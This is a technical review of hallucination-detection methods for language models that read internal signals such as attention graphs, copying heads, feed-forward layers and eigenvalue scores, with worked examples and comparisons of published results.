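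Their baselines suggest that much of this performance comes from training on labels. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, LapEigvals scored 0.889 with Llama-3.1-8B. A similar classifier that used only each token's attention to itself scored 0.843, and another that used only the sum of the logarithms of those weights for each head scored 0.842. *LLM-Check*, a detector that needs no labels, adds up essentially the same sums across heads, and its attention score reached only 0.532. The last two methods use much the same information, but the classifier can learn which heads to count and whether a higher value in each head indicates a hallucination or a correct answer. Learning from labels therefore adds about 0.3, and the features based on the bottleneck hypothesis add about 0.05 more.

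### Distance between the answer and the prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* introduces TOHA, which uses more of the graph's structure to look for contextual hallucinations. It turns each attention weight into a distance, 1 minus the weight, so that strongly linked tokens are close together. Then it finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. That total, divided by the number of answer tokens, is the head's divergence score.

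Suppose that token 1 in the table above is the prompt and tokens 2 and 3 are the answer. Token 2 attaches to the prompt at a distance of 0.4. Token 3 is 0.8 away from the prompt but only 0.3 from token 2, so it attaches through token 2. The total is 0.7, which gives a score of 0.35 per token. If token 3 had instead put 0.7 on itself, 0.2 on the prompt and 0.1 on token 2, its shortest link would be 0.8, and the score would rise to 0.6. Unlike the lookback ratio, this measure takes into account a token's indirect dependence on the passage. A high score should mean that some of the answer is only loosely connected to the prompt.

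The TOHA paper calls the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but it needs some labelled examples to choose attention heads. For each head, TOHA calculates the difference between the average score on hallucinated answers and the average on supported ones. It ranks the heads by this difference and averages the scores of the best few, up to ten. TOHA involves far less fitting than LapEigvals, although the choice of heads is still learned.

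On Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, question-answering datasets that supply a passage, but 0.66 and 0.60 on two sets of summaries. A baseline using only the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.71 and 0.60 on the same summaries. On Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.90 on CoQA but 0.56 on one set of summaries. This comparison includes eight baselines but not *Lookback Lens*, so it doesn't show whether the topology improves on simply comparing attention to the prompt with attention to the answer.

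A related detector, HalluZig, tracks how the attention graph changes from layer to layer. According to Alansari and Luqman, it trains a classifier on the results.

### Generated code

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, apply the same idea to code. They count a program as a hallucination if it fails its functional tests. This definition is broader than lack of support in the prompt, and it has the advantage of not needing a judge.

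CodeTD computes six numbers for each head. Two are the distance measure, taken from the answer to the prompt and from the prompt to the answer. Two more measure loops, again one in each direction. A loop forms when a chain of answer tokens links two prompt tokens. The last two are the average self-attention of the prompt tokens and of the answer tokens. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, then learns from these numbers.

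CodeTD was tested on two benchmarks of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with all solutions to one problem kept on the same side of the split. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, except for the token-probability score, which needs no training. The last column shows CodeTD trained and tested on the same benchmark.

| Model | Training → test | Token probabilities | LapEigvals | CodeTD | CodeTD, same benchmark |
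|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | HumanEval → MBPP | 63.8 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 81.4 |
| StarCoder2-7B | MBPP → HumanEval | 71.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 82.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval → MBPP | 57.7 | 60.7 | 69.5 | 83.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP → HumanEval | 65.0 | 64.2 | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval → MBPP | 62.7 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MBPP → HumanEval | 69.1 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 86.4 |
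| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval → MBPP | 60.3 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MBPP → HumanEval | 64.7 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | HumanEval → MBPP | 63.8 | 68.1 | 73.5 | 80.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | MBPP → HumanEval | 69.8 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 79.3 |

CodeTD has the best transfer score in eight of the ten rows, and token probabilities beat it in the other two. But it loses 13 points on average when tested on the other benchmark, only slightly less than the 14 to 15 that LapEigvals loses. Part of the loss may come from the prompts, since the MBPP prompts included a worked example, unlike the HumanEval prompts.

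CodeTD is based on the hypothesis that a model writes faulty code when its attention drifts away from the prompt. Several of the results fit this poorly. On HumanEval with DeepSeek-Coder, self-attention alone, without the topology, scored 84.2, compared with 86.4 for the full set of features. With StarCoder2, self-attention alone scored 83.4 and the full set 82.5. The topology is more useful in some of the transfer tests. When moving from MBPP to HumanEval, it raised the score with DeepSeek-Coder from 63.5 to 72.4, but lowered the score with StarCoder2.

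Voronkova and colleagues also ran programs written by one model through a second model and used the second model's attention. Magicoder's attention gave the best results for most of the generating models. If the signal came from the generating model losing track of the prompt, that model's own attention should have worked best. The features probably reflect, in part, how well the finished code matches the task, which any competent model could detect by processing the code.

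They also masked half the tokens in the middle of each prompt, which cut CodeLlama's share of correct programs from 25.9% to 15.0% but barely changed the share with valid syntax. They take this as direct evidence that less attention to the prompt causes errors, but masking also deletes information about the task, and a model would do worse without it wherever it attended.

CodeTD is therefore mostly a fitted detector. The paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect, saying in one place that low divergence marks code detached from the prompt and in another that high divergence does. The definition supports the second, but the classifier learns the direction from the labels, so the detector works either way. CodeTD also did worse than asking a much stronger model whether the code was correct. On MBPP programs written by DeepSeek-Coder, CodeTD scored 81.2, while DeepSeek-R1, with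 671 billion parameters, scored 89.9. Combining the two gave 93.2, so the attention features added something.

### A few heads or many

There is decent evidence that a few attention heads are enough to detect hallucinations. In TOHA's experiments, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from supported answers on every dataset compared. With CodeTD, keeping only 5% of the features caused no significant loss on MBPP. For RAUQ, the chosen head showed a difference between correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all the heads in a layer nearly erased it.

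RAUQ also selects mostly the same heads on different tasks. In 11 of the 13 layers it uses in Llama-3.1-8B, the head it selected most often was the same for translation and for conversational question answering. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this as evidence that certain heads are particularly sensitive to hallucination. But RAUQ selects heads by how much they attend to the preceding token, so the overlap shows only that the same heads attend strongly to that token on both tasks.

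The LapEigvals results suggest instead that the signal is spread across many heads and layers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the eigenvalues differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers in 91% of heads, although with thousands of answers even a slight difference can be statistically significant. A classifier that used all layers beat the best single layer in each of the three models.

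These findings are compatible if many heads carry overlapping information, and the strong correlations that Matys and colleagues found between heads suggest that they do. A few heads can then do nearly as well as the full set, even though most of the others are informative too. A head's place on a detector's short list is therefore weak evidence that it has a special role in producing errors.

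## Copying heads and knowledge layers in retrieval-augmented answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a collection of documents for text relevant to a user's question and add it to the prompt. They can still produce contextual hallucinations, even when the documents contain the right answer. According to *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), these errors arise when attention heads that copy from the documents contribute too little to the hidden state and feed-forward layers that supply remembered knowledge contribute too much.

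Suppose a retrieved page says a museum opens at 10 on Sundays, but most museums in the model's training data opened at 9. If the copying heads carry "10" forward only weakly and a late feed-forward layer strongly favours "9", the model writes "9". Unlike the hypothesis behind *Lookback Lens*, this one also covers what happens to information after a head has attended to it. It assumes that the documents are accurate and relevant.

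### Two scores

The external context score measures how close an answer token is to the text that a head attended to. For one head and one answer token, take the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and average their hidden states after the last layer. Call the result e, and call the answer token's own hidden state after the last layer x. The score is their cosine similarity:

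E = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction ("parametric" knowledge is knowledge stored in the weights). It uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step to an intermediate hidden state and so gives the next-token probabilities at that point. Let p be the probabilities just before the block, q the probabilities just after it, and m the average of the two. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

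P = ½ Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ Σ q · log(q/m)

The sums run over the vocabulary. P is 0 if the block leaves the prediction unchanged and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The detector uses only some of the heads and layers. A copying head is one that raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. Sun and colleagues estimate this tendency from each head's weight matrices, without running any text, and rank the heads by it. They pick the feed-forward layers whose scores correlate most strongly with hallucination in labelled answers. The score for a token is then

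H = α · (sum of P over the chosen layers) − β · (sum of E over the chosen heads)

and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens. Sun and colleagues call this a regression, but α is 1 in every setting they list, and they choose β and the numbers of heads and layers on validation data.

A faster version splits the documents and the answer into chunks. For each chunk of the answer, a head's attention picks out one chunk of the documents, and a separate text-embedding model measures how similar the two are.

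### One token with made-up numbers

This version of the museum example has one copying head, one feed-forward layer, α = 1 and β = 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, hidden states have two entries and the vocabulary contains only "10" and "9". All the numbers are invented.

The head attends mainly to two document tokens, whose final hidden states are (5, 1) and (3, 5), so e is (4, 3). The model writes "9", and the final state for that token is (0, 5). The external context score is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. Across the feed-forward block, the logit-lens probability of "10" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and that of "9" rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The parametric knowledge score is 0.13, so H is 0.13 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.01.

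Suppose the model writes "10" instead. The token's final state is (3, 4), which gives an external context score of 24/25 = 0.96. The block moves the probability of "10" only from 0.8 to 0.9, which gives a parametric knowledge score of 0.01. H is 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.96 = −0.18, so the detector rates "9" as more suspect than "10".

### Detection results

Sun and colleagues tested the detector on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), which covers summaries, question answering and information extraction with accurate documents. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. The two single-score columns are for the token version.

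| Model | Dataset | Parametric score only | Context score only | Both, tokens | Both, chunks | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 69.5 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 72.1 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | 61.0 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly (AC) | 66.7 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 71.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Dolly (AC) | 66.4 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 84.2 | 72.1 |
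| Llama-3-8B | Dolly (AC) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 73.5 | 70.4 |

On RAGTruth, the token version beats the best baseline by 0.4 to 4.3 points, and the context score alone comes within two points of the token version. On Dolly, the token version trails the best baseline for two of the three models, and the large gains come from the chunk version. The chunk version uses a separate embedding model to compare the answer with the documents, so some of its success may have little to do with the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

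The chosen settings also fit the hypothesis only loosely. For the token version on RAGTruth, the best setting for Llama-2-7B used one head and ten feed-forward layers, while the best for Llama-3-8B used three heads and 30 of the model's 32 layers. If nearly every layer counts as a knowledge layer, the setting does not narrow down the source of the error very much.

### Interventions on the heads and layers

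To test whether these components matter, Sun and colleagues disrupted them in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, amplified tenfold the output of the five feed-forward layers most related to hallucination. They measured the change in the probability that the model assigned to correct answers, and repeated both tests on nearby heads and layers as controls. Both interventions had significantly larger effects than the controls, though the paper shows their sizes only in a chart.

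This is good evidence that correct answers depend on the copying heads, but weaker evidence that the same components produce ordinary hallucinations. A tenfold increase is probably far larger than any that occurs in normal use, and disrupting any component that a correct answer needs would make that answer less likely.

Their method for reducing hallucinations, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), is a more direct test. When a token's score H passes a threshold, AARF scales up the copying heads' output and scales down the knowledge layers' output. The factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly. GPT-4o compared the answers produced with AARF to the unmodified model's answers, and Sun and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". AARF changes the heads and the layers together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The comparison covered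 only truthfulness, and an answer can become more truthful by leaving things out.

They also took hallucinated answers by Llama-2-7B and found the document passage that received the most attention while the model wrote each error. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage contained the information that the answer got wrong. So the model usually attended to the right passage but lost the information afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, but they did not test this.

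### What the two scores measure

Sun and colleagues designed the two scores to separate the influence of the documents from that of memory, but they acknowledge that the scores are only proxies. There are good reasons to doubt that the scores separate the two influences cleanly.

The external context score uses hidden states from after the last layer, which already include everything the feed-forward blocks have added. If a block pushes the answer away from the documents, this score falls too. The same answer-token state enters the score of every head, which may explain why 1,006 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B had higher average scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The difference is therefore hardly specific to copying heads. It was larger in heads that copy more, but the correlation was only 0.41.

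The parametric knowledge score ignores the direction of a change in probability. In the museum example, the block lowered the probability of "10" from 0.8 to 0.3. A block that raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, making the correct answer more likely, would get the same score of 0.13. A large change also doesn't show that the block drew on memory, because a feed-forward block receives whatever the attention heads have just added and may be working on copied information.

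Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both scores on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, using questions about companies' financial reports. They confirmed part of the original pattern, finding that truthful answers had higher external context scores in every head and hallucinated answers had higher parametric knowledge scores in nearly every layer. But they did not find the link between these differences and copying heads, so they gave a classifier the scores from all heads and layers, 476 in total, and removed redundant ones automatically.

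Tan and colleagues then used Qwen3-0.6B as a proxy for GPT-4.1 mini, whose internals are not public, by feeding it GPT-4.1 mini's answers. The detector's F1 was 75.4, close to the 76.9 GPT-5 scored when it judged the answers directly. The detector caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but more than a third of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 caught 66% and raised far fewer false alarms. The labels came from another detector, and the researchers dropped answers on which neither of two other language-model judges agreed with it, so the remaining cases were probably easier than average.

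The proxy result is useful in practice but hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because Qwen3-0.6B's feed-forward layers can't show how much GPT-4.1 mini relied on its own memory. The scores must reflect something about the answer and the documents, such as how closely each sentence matches a passage.

### Replacing the scores

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) keeps the two-part design but changes both measurements. Wang objects that two answers with the same meaning can get very different scores because their wording differs. SEReDeEP therefore uses semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The standard method is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so SEReDeEP trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. Its context score compares the prediction for the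 current token with those for the document tokens that a head attends to most. Its parametric score is the absolute difference between the predictions before and after a feed-forward block.

Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over ReDeEP. But the new scores test the original hypothesis less directly, because a change in uncertainty doesn't show whether information came from the documents or from memory. The scores also rely on probes of raw hidden states, so SEReDeEP combines the two kinds of detector.

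Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, point out that Sun and colleagues checked whether their scores relate to hallucination, but not whether those scores measure the use of documents or memory. LUMINA starts with a more direct test of document use. It runs the model on the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the next-token probabilities at each step. The distance measure accounts for how similar tokens are in meaning, so a shift from "10" to "ten" should count for less than a shift from "10" to "9".

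For memory, LUMINA tracks how late in the network the final prediction emerges:

I = Σ (1 − r) · l / Σ (l / h)

The sums run over every layer l except the last. At each layer, r is the logit-lens probability of the model's eventual top token, divided by that token's final probability and capped at 1, and h is the entropy of the logit-lens probabilities. A token whose probability reaches its final level only in the last few layers gets a high score. The hallucination score is half of I minus half of the document score. The method doesn't require selecting heads or layers.

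Yeh and colleagues checked these measures against four predictions. The document score should be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score should be higher without documents than with them, and higher for turning data into text than for summaries. All four predictions held on each of four models. These are sensible checks that ReDeEP lacked, but they are easy to pass. With more than 65,000 tokens, even small differences can be statistically significant, and a score can differ in the right direction between tasks without being accurate for any one token. A prediction that emerges late may also come from late copying or hard reasoning, not just recall.

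In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) drop the parametric score and focus on induction heads, which are copying heads that continue a pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes it more likely to come next. To find these heads, Kuleshova and colleagues run the model on a random sequence repeated twice and pick the heads that attend most strongly to the token that followed the current one last time.

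When an induction head has nothing to copy, it tends to attend to a sink, which can be the first token, a line break, or a punctuation mark. INTRYGUE measures this with a sink rate, the highest average attention weight that the answer's tokens give to any single position. A high rate suggests the head is inactive. The sink rate alone separated hallucinated from supported answers with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73.

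INTRYGUE multiplies the sink rate by the entropy of the next-token probabilities. With made-up numbers, an entropy of 1.5 gives a score of 1.2 when the sink rate is 0.8 and 0.3 when it is 0.2. INTRYGUE uses both because entropy alone raises false alarms on well-supported answers. Active induction heads make the model more confident, but they also seem to excite entropy neurons, which spread the probabilities out again.

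The experiments on induction heads have better controls than ReDeEP's. Kuleshova and colleagues took correct answers where the top five induction heads were active and replaced the output of those heads with its average value. The correct answers became less probable and entropy rose, and both effects were larger than when they did the same to five random heads. Like ReDeEP's interventions, though, this shows what correct answers depend on without showing what causes the wrong ones.

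### Results from other groups

Yeh et al. and Kuleshova et al. both ran ReDeEP as a baseline for their own rival methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. The table shows AUROC as a percentage. Entropy is the average over an answer's tokens, and the INTRYGUE column gives the method's version for long answers, which combines the lowest sink rate with the highest token entropy.

| Run by | Data | Model | Entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA | INTRYGUE |
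|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | RAGTruth, all tasks | Llama-2-7B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 76.5 | – |
| | | Llama-2-13B | 76.8 | 80.6 | 85.7 | – |
| | | Llama-3-8B | 70.7 | 75.0 | 74.5 | – |
| | | Mistral-7B | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.9 | – |
| | HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | 91.0 | 67.7 | 91.5 | – |
| | | Llama-2-13B | 78.3 | 76.5 | 91.7 | – |
| | | Mistral-7B | 91.9 | 78.7 | 99.0 | – |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | RAGTruth, questions | Llama-2-7B | 63 | 63 | 71 | 72 |
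| | | Llama-2-13B | 62 | 66 | 70 | 73 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 65 | 72 | 66 | 77 |
| | RAGTruth, summaries | Llama-2-7B | 62 | 59 | 54 | 60 |
| | | Llama-2-13B | 56 | 57 | 54 | 60 |
| | | Mistral-7B | 64 | 63 | 64 | 69 |

On RAGTruth as a whole, Yeh and colleagues reproduced ReDeEP's original token-version results to within about a point. Its advantage over simple baselines is less certain. The original paper reports an AUROC of 59.1 for entropy on Llama-2-13B, while Yeh and colleagues measured 76.8. The original also lists identical scores for entropy, perplexity and two other baselines on the 7B and 13B models, which is probably a copying error. On HalluRAG, a set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia articles, ReDeEP did worse than entropy on all three models.

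Kuleshova and colleagues scored each task separately and got lower figures, from 57 to 72 for ReDeEP. One possible reason is that models hallucinate more often on some tasks than others, so a detector tested on all tasks together raises its score partly by telling them apart. Their figures are also averages over five runs on subsamples, with standard deviations of up to ten points, so most of the gaps between methods on summaries are too small to show which method is better.

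On HalluRAG, LUMINA has a clear lead for Llama-2-13B and a smaller one for Mistral, but entropy nearly matches it for Llama-2-7B. INTRYGUE improves on entropy for long answers to questions. On CoQA, where answers are short, its short-answer version was within a point of plain average entropy for five of the six models.

### When relying on memory is not an error

ReDeEP and LUMINA both treat reliance on memory as a warning sign, but a model needs memory even to summarize faithfully, if only to know what the words mean. Sun and colleagues looked at correct answers to questions that the model could also answer without documents, and found that these answers had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than hallucinated ones. This again compares correct answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't show what happens when a model correctly answers from memory because the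 documents don't help.

LUMINA's mistakes suggest that this happens fairly often. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 false alarms on RAGTruth, and it attributed 24% to poor documents and another 32% to wrong labels. When the documents were poor, the model either said it couldn't answer or filled the gap from its own knowledge, and LUMINA flagged the answer for making little use of the documents. Of 50 missed hallucinations, 64% were in summaries, where most of the text follows the source and one unsupported claim barely changes the average.

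INTRYGUE has a similar problem with answers that the model must work out rather than copy. On yes-or-no answers in CoQA, its false-alarm rate with Llama-3.1-8B was 43%, compared with 31% for entropy alone.

Faithfulness to the documents can also conflict with truth. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that INTRYGUE will give a low uncertainty score when a model accurately repeats a document that is wrong. A model that used its memory to correct the document would tend to get a worse score than one that copied the mistake.

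## Eigenvalue scores over hidden states

ReDeEP and most of its successors measure the influence of supplied documents, so they are of little use when a question comes without any. Eigenvalue scores need no documents because they measure only how spread out a set of hidden states is. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced the best known of these scores, EigenScore, in *INSIDE* (2024). It is based on the idea that when a model is asked the same question repeatedly, its answers will vary more if it is making them up than if it has learned the answer.

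### From ten answers to one score

EigenScore takes five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues use ten.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token after the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each hidden state the average of its own entries. Then take the dot product of every pair of hidden states, including each one with itself. With ten answers, these fill a 10 × 10 matrix, C.
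4. Add a small constant, α = 0.001, to each entry on the diagonal of C. This raises every eigenvalue by 0.001, so all of them have logarithms.
5. Average the logarithms of the K eigenvalues, where K is the number of answers:

E = (1/K) · (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

A large eigenvalue means that the hidden states extend far along the corresponding direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.001 means that they do not extend along it at all. If the answers all agree, their hidden states point the same way, so one eigenvalue is large and the rest stay near 0.001. Disagreement among the answers raises more of the eigenvalues, so a higher score suggests a hallucination.

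This made-up example has three answers and hidden states of two entries each. It omits the subtraction in step 3, which would put every two-entry vector on a single line. The logarithms are base 10, which matches the scores Chen and colleagues report.

| | Agreeing answers | Disagreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 0.1), (1, 0), (1, −0.1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) |
| Rows of C | (1.01, 1, 0.99), (1, 1, 1), (0.99, 1, 1.01) | (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) |
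| Eigenvalues | 3, 0.02, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| After adding 0.001 | 3.001, 0.021, 0.001 | 2.001, 1.001, 0.001 |
| Logarithms | 0.48, −1.68, −3 | 0.30, 0.00, −3 |
| Score | −1.40 | −0.90 |

An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some nonzero vector without otherwise changing it. Each row of the agreeing matrix adds up to 3, so the matrix turns (1, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 3), and 3 is an eigenvalue. The matrix also turns (1, 0, −1) into (0.02, 0, −0.02) and (1, −2, 1) into zeros, so its other eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0. The disagreeing matrix doubles (1, 0, −1), leaves (0, 1, 0) unchanged and turns (1, 0, 1) into zeros, so its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0.

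The eigenvalues add up to about 3 in both cases. The scores differ because that total is split between two directions when the answers disagree. One eigenvalue is 0 in both cases because three vectors in a plane have at most two independent directions. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so they can have ten independent directions.

### Why the score is a kind of entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by pointing out that it matches the entropy of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points. In n dimensions, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix S has the density

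f(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) · det(S)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Its entropy is the average of −log f(x), which has three parts:

h = (n/2) log 2π + ½ log det(S) + ½ · average of (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

The average in the last part is always n, because the expression is a sum of n squared standard normal variables and each has an average of 1. Only the middle part depends on S. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so

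h = ½ (log λ₁ + … + log λ_n) + constant

EigenScore adds up the same logarithms but divides by K instead of 2. When K is fixed, both scores rank questions in the same order.

The match is only approximate. A covariance matrix measures spread around the average point, so computing one would mean subtracting the average answer from each hidden state. EigenScore instead subtracts the average of each hidden state's own entries, which leaves in whatever the answers have in common. In the example, subtracting the average answer, (1, 0), from the agreeing vectors would remove the eigenvalue of 3 and leave only 0.02. The real score therefore depends a little on how long the hidden state vectors are, as well as on how much they differ. Ten points are also far too few to establish that the cloud is Gaussian.

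### Results on question answering

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on two question-answering datasets that supply a passage (CoQA and SQuAD) and two used without one (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). They counted an answer as correct if a separate embedding model rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.9. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the sampled answers overlaps.

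| Model | Method | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| | Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| | EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 84.7 |
| | Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 82.9 |
| | EigenScore | 79.5 | 83.8 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | Perplexity | 60.9 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
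| | Lexical similarity | 71.2 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 78.2 |
| | EigenScore | 76.5 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 80.3 |

EigenScore beats lexical similarity by 3 to 9 points on the first three datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, it barely beats lexical similarity on the LLaMA models and does worse than perplexity on all three models.

One example suggests why EigenScore does better than comparing wording. When asked from whom the United States won its independence, LLaMA-7B answered "Britain", "England" and "Great Britain" in different samples. Lexical similarity wrongly counted these as disagreement, but their hidden states were close enough for EigenScore to accept the answer.

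Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) got weaker results when they used EigenScore as a baseline for their own method in *HIDE and Seek*. Averaged over four datasets, EigenScore scored 67.0 on Llama-3.2-3B and 66.5 on Llama-3-8B, while lexical similarity scored 68.6 and 68.1. They sampled five answers instead of ten, which probably explains some of the drop. Independent tests have also placed EigenScore below plain probes.

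Sampling the answers uses the most compute. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of answers sampled, up to about 15, and then levelled off. Computing the score took only 0.06 seconds per question.

### When the model repeats a mistake

EigenScore's main weakness is that a model looks certain when it gives the same wrong answer every time. Asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B kept naming the Detroit Red Wings, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.235 and the other nine were 0.001, so the score was (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. Asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, the model kept giving the correct answer, "electors", and the score was also −2.63. Both scores were below the cut-off of −1.74, so EigenScore accepted both answers.

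Changing the cut-off cannot fix this. The model computes the same hidden state each time it gives the same answer to the same question, so ten identical answers produce ten identical vectors. The score can then reflect only the length of those vectors. They might contain evidence that the answer is false, but EigenScore would discard it.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is feature clipping. They noticed that some entries of the hidden state in the second-to-last layer take extreme values, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Clipping limits each entry h to a range:

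clipped h = h_min if h < h_min; h_max if h > h_max; otherwise h

The clipping limits come from a running store of 3,000 token states and cut off roughly the highest and lowest 0.2% of each entry's values. Clipping changes what the model writes, so previously identical answers may differ.

On CoQA and Natural Questions, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the largest gain for any method was 1.8. When Chen and colleagues took the clipping limits from the current input alone, EigenScore did worse than with no clipping (78.1 against 79.3 on CoQA).

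The paper also shows three cases in which the model repeated an answer marked as wrong, but they give little support for clipping. Clipping left the one clear mistake undetected. Asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model named Freddie Mercury every time. After clipping, one sample out of ten gave the right singer, Clare Torry, and the score rose only to −2.38.

The two cases that clipping flagged were arguably not mistakes. One question asked for the top five wine-producing states. The model answered "California", which produces the most wine in the United States, but the reference answer was "Washington". The other asked who you are in Assassin's Creed 4. The model named Edward Kenway, the main character, but the reference answer was "third-person perspective". In both cases clipping made the model less consistent about a reasonable answer, and the scoring counted this as a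 success.

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti et al., NeurIPS 2024) raises the related objection that EigenScore is computed from a set of samples, whereas a user sees one answer. When asked who said "Have you no sense of decency", LLaMA-7B correctly named Joseph Welch in five of its ten samples and named Joseph McCarthy or Stalin in the others. The score of −1.85 was just low enough to pass, and it would have been the same whichever answer the user had seen.

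### Scores from a single answer

*LLM-Check* avoids sampling by comparing the tokens of one text instead of the last tokens of several answers. Its hidden score takes the hidden states of all m tokens in the prompt and answer, forms the m × m matrix of their dot products and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. This is EigenScore's calculation without the centring. Sriramanan and colleagues reason that a model often gives the true answer in some of its samples, so it should be sensitive to false statements in a text it processes. They treat higher scores, which mean more diffuse hidden states, as evidence of hallucination. The detector needs only one pass over the text, and they report speed-ups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods. It can also run on a substitute model when the one that wrote the answer is closed.

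*LLM-Check* also has an attention score, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. This too is an average of log-eigenvalues, since the eigenvalues of an attention map are its diagonal entries. In the tests by Binkowski and colleagues, the score reached AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, and LapEigvals easily beat it.

Researchers disagree on whether a high attention score indicates hallucination. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, associate hallucination with a higher score. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats strong self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its previous steps, and weak self-attention as a sign of hallucination.

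Yeats and colleagues ran the most informative test of these scores. They wrote question-and-answer pairs about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. Then they introduced one type of defect at a time into the answers, ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its internals. The table gives the AUROC over all three subjects, at the best layer for each test and the most severe level of each defect.

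| Defect | Hidden score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Hesitant wording, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Several contradictory answers in a row | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut off early | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both scores detect irrelevant answers very well but false answers poorly. They also rate self-contradicting answers as safer than correct ones, probably because self-contradicting answers repeat near-identical sentences, which produce similar hidden states and so shrink the eigenvalues.

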